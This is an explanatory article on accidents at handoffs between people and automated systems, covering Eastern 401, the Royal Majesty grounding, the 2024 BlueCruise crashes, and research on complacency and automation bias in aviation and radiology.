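# Failures at the Handoff Between People and Automated Systems

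## How people and automated systems share control

Automation is the use of a device or system to do, on its own, a job that a person used to do. This definition, from the chapter *Automation* (2003) in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, covers autopilots, thermostats, cars that steer themselves and AI programs that write software. Very little of this automation removes people altogether. A pilot switches the autopilot on and has to notice if it goes wrong. A programmer gives an AI coding agent a task and approves some of its steps. These are examples of handoffs, the points where control, a decision or a piece of information passes between a person and a machine, or from one automated system to another. Many accidents begin at handoffs, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have spent decades studying why.

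### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 from New York was preparing to land at Miami with 176 people aboard. When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked in place did not come on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reconstructed the next eight minutes almost second by second.

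According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer took out the light's lens assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer down into an electronics bay to look at the nose gear through an optical sight, and for about two minutes the captain and first officer discussed how the lens might have been put in wrong. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signaled that the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude, but nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent.

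A minute later a controller in Miami noticed that his radar display showed the flight at 900 feet. Momentary false readings were common and he had no doubt about the aircraft's safety, so he asked the crew only how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the ground. Ninety-nine people died, and two survivors died later of their injuries.

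The altitude changed for a fairly trivial reason. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, a review of accidents involving automation, attributes the change to a light force on the control wheel, which released the autopilot's altitude-hold function but left the rest of the autopilot on. None of the crew knew that they now had to hold 2,000 feet themselves.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, put more weight on the autopilot and considered its poor feedback to the crew about its own state a major factor. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Most later autopilots sound or flash an alert when they disconnect, and some continue until the pilot responds.

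### Supervisory control

The crew of Flight 401 were working under what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Sheridan and Nadler divide the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer what to do (by programming it or setting its controls), monitoring, intervening when the automation fails or meets something it cannot handle, and learning from the experience. The crew did the planning and teaching well enough, but their monitoring lapsed, so they intervened too late.

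In practice, people stay when a system is automated, but their work changes. They also inherit the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation". Sheridan and Nadler trace the root problem to the belief that automation simply replaces people, so human error will disappear with them.

The phrase "human in the loop" is literal in Sheridan's diagrams of remotely operated machines, where readings flow from the sensors through a computer to the person, and commands flow back to the motors. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that AI decision systems generally have no such return path, and that the phrase is often used to reassure without specifying anything. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the outcome and what evidence there is for it. Both questions seem sensible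 for any supervised machine, including aircraft.

### Stages and levels of automation

Calling a task "automated" tells the reader little unless it is clear which part is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The altitude-hold function on Flight 401 covered all four, since it measured the altitude, compared it with the target, chose a correction and moved the controls. The chime covered only the first two, detecting the deviation but leaving the choice and the action to a crew who were busy with a light.

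Sheridan and William Verplank, working on undersea robots in the 1970s, drew up a scale of how much say the person keeps. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Further up, it suggests options, then picks one and carries it out if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. Near the top, it acts first and reports afterwards, or reports only when asked, and at the highest level it ignores the person. Small steps on this scale can matter a good deal. An inattentive supervisor who does nothing will block an action that needs approval but let through one that only allows a veto. Sheridan and Nadler add that no level guarantees safety, and that the accidents they collected happened at several levels.

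SAE International, an engineering standards body, maintains a separate scale for road vehicles. The scale sorts driving features by what the system does and what the person still has to do.

| Level | SAE name | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving |
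| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watch the road and be ready to act at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it must | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

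The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for handoffs. At Level 2, the driver has to catch failures that the system does not detect. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but has to respond to a takeover request, the system's signal that a person must resume control. A higher level does not mean a safer system. A Level 3 feature usually requires less of the driver than a Level 2 feature, but it occasionally requires considerably more.

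### Four kinds of handoff

Handoffs differ in who gives and who receives, and ordinary life supplies examples of each kind.

- A machine returns control to a person. A car's lane-centring system loses sight of the road markings, beeps and stops steering.
- A person delegates to a machine. Someone types the name of a town into a navigation app, picks the wrong one of two towns with that name, and drives off.
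- A machine asks a person. A bank's fraud software holds a card payment and texts the customer to ask whether it is genuine.
- A machine passes its output to another machine. A calendar app copies a flight time from an email in the wrong time zone, and the phone's alarm goes off by it.

One accident can contain several of these. The captain of Flight 401 delegated the altitude to the autopilot, and no one noticed any signal when control of it returned to the crew a few minutes later. Some of what went wrong has a name in the later literature. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its risks warrant because it usually works. Mode confusion is believing that a system is in one state when it is in another. Five seconds before impact, the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet, which fits this description well.

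Failures of delegation can be just as hard to notice. Sheridan and Nadler describe a US soldier in Afghanistan in December 2001 who entered the correct coordinates for an air strike into a handheld satellite-navigation device, then changed its battery because it was low. When the device restarted, it reset the coordinates to its own position, as its designers intended. The strike landed there and, by their account, killed two dozen people.

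### What a collection of accidents can show

Sheridan and Nadler wrote their review for a NASA programme on the future of air traffic control. They count 37 accidents in the abstract and 38 in the text. The cases involve systems as varied as airliners, a cruise ship, a nuclear reactor, a hospital infusion pump and a video recorder's remote control. They do not say how they chose the cases. They condensed each story from a longer account, and many of those accounts come from books about bad design, which would tend to favour vivid cases and ones where design was at fault. Not every case involves automation. They say automation did not contribute to the Concorde crash of 2000, but they included it because they worried that remote control towers might make debris on runways harder to spot.

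For each event, one author judged which of four kinds of cause applied: hardware and software design, procedures, management, or training. All four were common. The following counts come from the marks in their table.

| Group | Events | Events with more than one kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 20 | 12 |
| Other vehicles, including spacecraft | 6 | 6 |
| Process control, such as reactors and chemical plants | 5 | 4 |
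| Other systems, such as medical devices and a ballot paper | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 29 |

Nine events have a single kind of cause, 23 have two, five have three, and one, the Three Mile Island reactor accident, has all four. One expert made these judgements, with no second rater for comparison, so the exact split deserves little weight. Still, the cases make it hard to believe that one bad decision by one person usually explains an accident.

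The review cannot provide a failure rate, because that requires a denominator, such as the number of flights or hours in which the same handoff could have failed. One entry does include rates for tyre failures. Concorde's tyres burst or deflated about once in 3,000 flights, compared with once in 100,000 for the Airbus A340. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often crews miss an altitude chime. Accident reports don't record the occasions when a pilot noticed the descent and pulled back on the wheel, or the crashes that autopilots have prevented by flying more steadily than tired people do.

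Larger collections have the same problem. Gawron cites an FAA team that in 1996 reviewed accident and incident reports, along with confidential reports from flight crews. Wrong settings figured in 28 percent of the reports and poor awareness of modes in only 6 percent. The team suspected that the second figure was too low because people have difficulty reporting something they weren't aware of. Both figures are also shares of reports, so they would not show how often these problems occur in flight even if pilots recognized every one.

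A collection of cases can show that a mechanism exists and recurs. Two decades after Flight 401, the automatic throttle of an Airbus A300 off the Florida coast disengaged without the pilots noticing. The main cues were an indicator that changed from green to amber and a button light that went out. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the pilots had set, and stalled. The manufacturer and the disengaged function were different from those in Flight 401, but in both cases the pilots did not know that the automation had stopped doing a task and that they now had to do it.

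### Weak links and blame

Calling handoffs a weak link is a claim about where failures occur. It does not mean that most accidents happen there, that people would do better without the automation, or that any particular party is to blame. The last point is easy to forget because most handoffs involve an identifiable person.

*Perspectives on Human Error*, a survey of the research, describes how early inquiries into aircraft accidents would show that the pilot had the data needed to act correctly and then conclude that the pilot was the cause, as the nearest person who could have acted differently. The psychologist Paul Fitts and a colleague studied the cockpits instead. They found that pilots misread instruments and operated the wrong control relatively often, in regular ways that followed from the design of the displays and the layout of the controls. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning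 from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, later proposed treating such events as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, rather than blaming either human error or too much automation.

The anthropologist M. C. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe the habit of blaming the nearest person when an automated system fails. That person absorbs the moral and legal responsibility despite having limited control over the system, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

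Her first case is the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve on the reactor opened as designed but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Sheridan and Nadler note that the valve's light showed only that the valve had received the command to shut. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at length and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that without the "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

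Elish accepts that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse. But she objects to how much of the responsibility was placed on them, when the managers who had neglected maintenance and the designers of the control room had at least as much influence over what happened.

Operators sometimes do breach clear duties, and a theory that always moves the blame upwards would excuse them. Sheridan and Nadler's collection includes a private pilot who took off into cloud in 1997 without being qualified to fly on instruments, apparently relying on his satellite navigation, and hit a ridge two hours later. He is hard to describe as a crumple zone. Their case from a Japanese nuclear fuel plant is less clear. Two workers died after mixing uranium in a wide vessel instead of the narrow column that would have prevented a chain reaction, but the plant's quality-assurance staff had approved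 the shortcut.

One reasonable way to sort such cases is by whether the person had the information, time and authority to act differently. At Three Mile Island the operators had the authority, but their information was wrong. The crew of Flight 401 are harder to excuse, because they had working altimeters, 94 seconds between the chime and the impact, and complete authority over the aircraft. Watching the flight path is also one of the clearest duties a pilot has. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a page of lessons from the accident, also faults an improper division of duties on the flight deck, since nobody was assigned only to fly while the others dealt with the light. A half-second chime was still not an adequate warning. Even if the crew failed in their duty, the designers could also have built a poor handoff, and finding the crew at fault would not fix it.

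## Complacency: failing to watch a system that usually works

Someone who supervises a reliable machine finds nothing wrong on nearly every check, and after a while most people check less. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found three elements common to most definitions of complacency: a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and therefore misses a fault or notices it late. The last element is a little awkward because it makes complacency depend on whether a fault occurs, even though a supervisor who never looks at a gauge is just as careless when nothing breaks.

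Complacency overlaps with fatigue, distraction and trust, and accident reports often fail to distinguish them. A tired operator gets worse at everything, whereas a complacent one may do the manual tasks very well and miss faults only in the automated ones. Drivers read text messages in ordinary cars too, so distraction points to complacency only if the driver reads the message because the car is doing the steering. Trust is an attitude, while complacency is something people do or fail to do. A pilot can trust an autopilot and still check it every minute because the procedure requires it, and a nurse can distrust an infusion pump but be too busy to look at it.

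### Attention goes to the other tasks

Pilots and investigators had used the word "complacency" for years before Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the effect in a laboratory, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants in a simulated cockpit kept a drifting marker centred with a joystick, balanced fuel between tanks, and were responsible for a set of engine gauges. An automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected most faults, and the participants had to step in when it missed one.

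For some participants the routine caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For others it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Participants with the steady routine caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 percent for those with the changeable one. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment the researchers removed the joystick and the fuel tanks, leaving only the gauges. Participants then detected the missed faults very well, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

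Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention moves to whatever else needs doing. The second result counts against the idea that steady automation simply makes people lazy or bored, because they should then have done badly even with nothing but gauges to look at. The manual tasks demand a response every few seconds and the automated one hardly ever does, so the operator gives it less and less attention, and each uneventful stretch seems to confirm that this was sensible. Someone approving an AI agent's hundredth request of the day may be in a similar position.

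Later studies traced this shift through people's eye movements. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a decision aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped when it worked. But when it failed to flag a conflict, controllers were worse at detecting it than they were without the aid, and those who missed it had fixated less often on the radar display. Where people look doesn't fully explain what they miss, however. When Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the joystick task, so that both were in view at once, participants still missed faults.

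The controllers were professionals, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. Telling people to be careful also seems to achieve little. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They warned one group that the aid could be wrong and let another see it give wrong diagnoses during training. The group that had seen it fail checked more of the evidence behind its later diagnoses than the warned group did, though still not all of it.

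### How often a supervisor should look

To say that someone checked a system too rarely implies that there is a right rate. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected in *Attention and Complacency* that researchers had mostly not worked out that rate. Those researchers had counted missed faults, but even a person who divides attention perfectly among several jobs will miss some. If a system never failed, the best policy would be never to look at it. Moray and Inagaki argued that a person is complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate, and that checking more often wastes effort needed for other tasks.

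A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that a look at a gauge takes a couple of seconds that would have been worth 1 unit on another task. The system fails silently once in 100 hours, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed causes a loss of 120 units. If the operator looks every *T* minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average. Looking then takes 60/*T* units an hour away from other tasks, and the expected loss from failures is 0.01 × 120 × *T*/2, or 0.6*T*, units an hour.

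| Interval between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected loss, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 0.6 | 60.6 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 36 | 37 |

The best interval is 10 minutes, where the two costs are equal. If the system improves so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, the best interval rises to 100 minutes. An operator who follows that schedule will take 50 minutes on average to notice a failure. An investigator would probably call this complacency, even though any other interval would have cost more in the long run.

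The objection is logically sound, but it helps real operators less than it seems to. The calculation requires knowing how often the system fails and how much harm a failure would do, and supervisors rarely know either. It also assumes that damage builds up gradually. If a crash can be prevented only within a few seconds, looking later is useless, so the longest sensible interval between looks depends on that window, however rare the failure. In the 1993 experiment, even the better routine missed two faults every ten minutes, which makes it hard to believe that ignoring two-thirds of its misses was optimal, though nobody had calculated the optimum. Bahner and colleagues came closer to meeting the objection, because they could list the readings each diagnosis required and count how many the students had skipped.

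### Whether the word explains anything

Safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that "complacency" names an outcome but is treated as its cause. A crew is judged complacent because it missed a warning, and its complacency is then used to explain why it missed the warning. They argued that definitions don't help much because they tend to replace the word with another broad term, such as "overconfidence" or "self-satisfaction", without describing a mechanism that could be proved wrong.

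Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose four stages of automation were described earlier, replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They defended the three constructs in the title and treated complacency mainly as a result of too much trust. They argued that many experiments support these constructs, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires and distinguish them from performance.

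Resolving the dispute depends on whether anyone measured attention separately from the miss. Experimenters did, and their results could have contradicted the prediction that complacency would appear when people had several tasks and fade when they had only one. Accident investigators often have less evidence, perhaps only the outcome and a survivor's memory, and then the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel describe is a real danger.

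### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket at about 10:25 the following evening, with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's 1997 report, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had separated within an hour of departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It signaled the change with a brief series of chirps and small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates, and the ship ended up about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

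The officers plotted their position every hour, more than thirty times in all, but they took each position from the GPS receiver, so the plots kept agreeing with the planned track. A separate Loran-C radio-navigation receiver was working on the bridge throughout and would have exposed the error, but they treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. On the last evening the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He assumed it was that buoy without checking by eye, but it was a different one. The officer who relieved him told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, and later did not act when lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the route.

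This still looks like complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard. If the receiver lost its signal only once in 10,000 hours, and every unnoticed loss ended in a $7 million grounding, the expected loss would be $700 for each hour at sea, far more than the value of the minute it takes to compare two receivers. But the officers were checking the GPS against itself, so checking twice as often would have changed nothing.

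The NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on automation first in its probable cause. It also named the company's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to respond to signs that the ship was off course. Complacency does not explain most of these factors, including an alarm that sounded only very briefly. The grounding was also a case of mode confusion, because the officers misjudged their receiver's state.

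### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Unlike the *Royal Majesty* investigators, investigators of two recent car crashes had a record of where the drivers were looking. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways and tracks their gaze with a camera on the steering column. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers the two crashes, eight days apart, in which 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles at night.

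| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Clear view of the stopped vehicle | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if traffic blocked it |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze at the road, last 5 seconds | 1 second | 5 seconds |
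| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, traffic was light, and a driver ahead of him had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda stopped in the centre lane. He spent four of the five seconds before the crash looking at the console screen, in three glances of 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. After each one he looked at the road for 0.4 seconds or less. The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

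The rating followed from how the alert timer worked. The system warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back could reset the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, spending 57.6 seconds of every minute looking away. At the San Antonio car's speed, a car would travel more than 500 feet each time the driver looked away.

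The actual driver's glances at the screen were much shorter than that, so the timer never passed 1.6 seconds in his last five seconds. He had received two alerts in the half-minute before the crash, so he had also looked away twice for at least 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. European testers, by contrast, require a 2-second look at the road before the count of repeated glances resets.

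A very short look at the road is a poor check, particularly when the driver does not expect a hazard. In a laboratory study cited by the NTSB (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), people who briefly viewed road scenes missed 57 percent of the hazards when only 1 percent of the scenes contained one, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. The San Antonio driver looked at the road three times in five seconds, but none of those looks lasted long enough for him to work out that the Honda was not moving. His case is therefore hard to classify under a definition of complacency based on how often someone looks.

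The driver's distraction is well documented. The NTSB attributes it to overreliance on the automation, citing his pattern of glances, the earlier alerts, and signs that he understood the system. This inference is reasonable, but there is no record of how he read a navigation screen when he was steering the car himself. It is supported mainly by several road studies that the NTSB cites, in which other drivers looked away for longer, or handled devices more, with partial automation on. Fatigue seems a less likely explanation. A single image from two seconds before impact showed one eye apparently closed and the other partly open, but investigators found no evidence that he was tired.

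The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence for complacency because the driver had been drinking, which makes it hard to say how much the automation contributed. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. The monitoring system recorded her eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds, but the camera's only image showed her holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver look at a phone in the same position in a similar car, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield every time. Holding the phone there would have let her use it without triggering an alert, and the NTSB took this, along with the earlier alert, as a sign of overreliance.

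### Braking and speed

Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate in either. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of 0, when braking required 5. The car's software requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the driver received it. Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. US testers had tested the braking only at speeds up to 25 mph.

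The adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that sets the speed, had a further limit. Above 65 mph, it did not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking when the sensors mistook signs and bridges for cars. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit. The omission casts some doubt on the finding that the San Antonio driver understood the system. Drivers can hardly judge how closely to watch for a failure that the manual leaves out, and the system looks more capable than it is each time a car moves out of the way in time.

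Speed mattered more in Philadelphia. The car had a feature that could adjust the cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. Investigators inferred that the feature was off because the car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car could still have approached at 65 mph if the feature had been on at its loosest setting. At 45 mph, an attentive driver would have had a clear view for nearly 8 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help.

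The NTSB listed the optional speed control and its 20 mph tolerance among the deficiencies in Ford's design. It added that drivers could turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and that the hands-free mode stayed available in work zones with reduced limits. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new vehicles to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes need only activate. The standard would have required the Philadelphia car to stop in time if it had been travelling at the speed limit.

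### Causes, and Ford's reply

For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, and attributed that distraction to overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position contributed. The Honda's driver was very drunk, which may be why he had stopped there. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and her distraction due to overreliance on the system and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise contributed.

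In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". The first point is compatible with the findings, because the investigators criticised how Ford designed the system and did not describe a broken part. The second is misleading for San Antonio, where the investigators ruled out that the Ford driver was intoxicated. David Shepardson of Reuters reported a narrower statement from Ford, that the Ford driver was impaired in one of the two crashes. Ford also said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

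The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitoring system in new vehicles warn drivers when their short glances away from the road add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts so that drivers don't look away for long. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be enabled whenever BlueCruise is on and to tighten the speed tolerance. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require better driver monitoring across the industry, and the Department of Transportation to issue design guidelines for partial automation. It also criticised NHTSA for missing a 2024 deadline for a rule on technology to stop impaired driving. The NTSB can only make recommendations. NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise when the NTSB published its findings.

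Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said at the hearing that such systems are convenient but do not improve safety, because people rely on them too much (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). Ford is meanwhile extending what its system does. On 3 December 2026, the company announced a second generation that will drive from highway on-ramp to off-ramp, still under the driver's supervision (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*).

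It is hard to establish how often drivers stop monitoring BlueCruise and how often they crash as a result. Drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with it, according to a Ford count reported in Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving its partial automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal. But Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks late, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month late, when NTSB investigators called. The data Ford received from its cars did not include whether the airbags had deployed. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer saved no data about the crash, and no federal rule required it to. The NTSB therefore asked NHTSA to require that cars with partial automation record how it was operating and notify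 the manufacturer of serious crashes. Until cars do both, the 35 reports are a minimum, and dividing them by the miles driven could understate the crash rate.

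## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and approving wrong actions

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked their position often, but only against the receiver that was wrong. Their mistake was automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice, or the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a mental shortcut in which people use the machine's output instead of searching for information.

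The shortcut produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when pharmacy software gives no warning about two drugs that interact dangerously and the pharmacist dispenses both. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when the software suggests ten times the right dose and the pharmacist dispenses it.

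Omission errors overlap with complacency. A pilot who stops scanning the engine gauges, expecting an alarm to sound if anything goes wrong, is checking too rarely and is also treating the alarm's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. Commission errors are easier to tell apart from complacency, because the person may be paying close attention to the machine. The pharmacist may read the suggested dose twice and never open the patient's file. She may open the file and explain away what it shows, or look at the patient's weight and fail to take it in. Telling her to check more often would do little to prevent the last two errors.

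### When following the machine is reasonable

A person can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose a trainee radiologist classifies scans as normal or suspicious and is right 80 percent of the time. A program doing the same job is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 scans, they will disagree on 230, with the program right on 190 and the trainee on 40. If she knows these figures and has no other evidence about which of them is right on a given scan, she should go with the program whenever they disagree. She will then get 950 scans right instead of 800.

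The trainee will also abandon a correct reading 40 times. Anyone who later reviews one of those files will find a shadow on the image, a note that she saw it, and a decision to ignore it because the computer disagreed. It will look like a typical commission error, although she made the best decision she could with what she knew.

The example depends on her having no better evidence about the particular scan. Her 80 percent is an average, and she will be nearly certain about some scans. She may also have information the program lacks, such as that the patient had surgery in that spot last year. Deferring to the machine becomes hard to defend when a person has evidence that settles the matter and could easily check it.

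### The early experiments

Linda Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA on work with Mosier, describes an experiment that met this standard. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right, so they had no good reason to trust the aid when it conflicted with them.

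The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one aided student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

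Yet the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against about 84 for students without the aid. That was barely more than the 88 they would have scored by always following the aid. They responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events on which it failed, but got about five wrong on which it had prompted them correctly.

The students guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, yet they still followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect. Too much faith in its accuracy therefore doesn't explain their errors very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they relied on it to do the monitoring, not just to supply information. However, they answered those questions after the flights and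 may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either error, though the experimenters had given that person a sheet of multiplication problems to do at the same time. Printing the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not help, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to question, while an omission error occurs when the system gives no prompt.

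The students were novices with little at stake, so the results for professionals matter more. Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar traps. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for accident investigators, who often have to ask surviving crews what the instruments showed.

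### Doctors given wrong advice

Many of the later experiments have been in medicine, partly because experts can agree beforehand on the right answer for a scan or a written case. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

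| Radiologist's experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, and experience reduced it but did not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, praises the study's design but warns against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated. The table also doesn't show how these radiologists did without advice, so some of the gap between right and wrong advice could come from the right advice helping them.

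Some of it could also be reasonable deference. An inexperienced reader who has just seen ten plausible suggestions in a row is in much the same position as the trainee in the example above. Inexperienced readers also had less confidence in their own grades, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. Deference is harder to justify for the very experienced readers, who still graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

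In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers read 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI program's marks and once without. On some scans, the program marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience appears to have protected readers completely here, though with only nine readers this could easily be luck.

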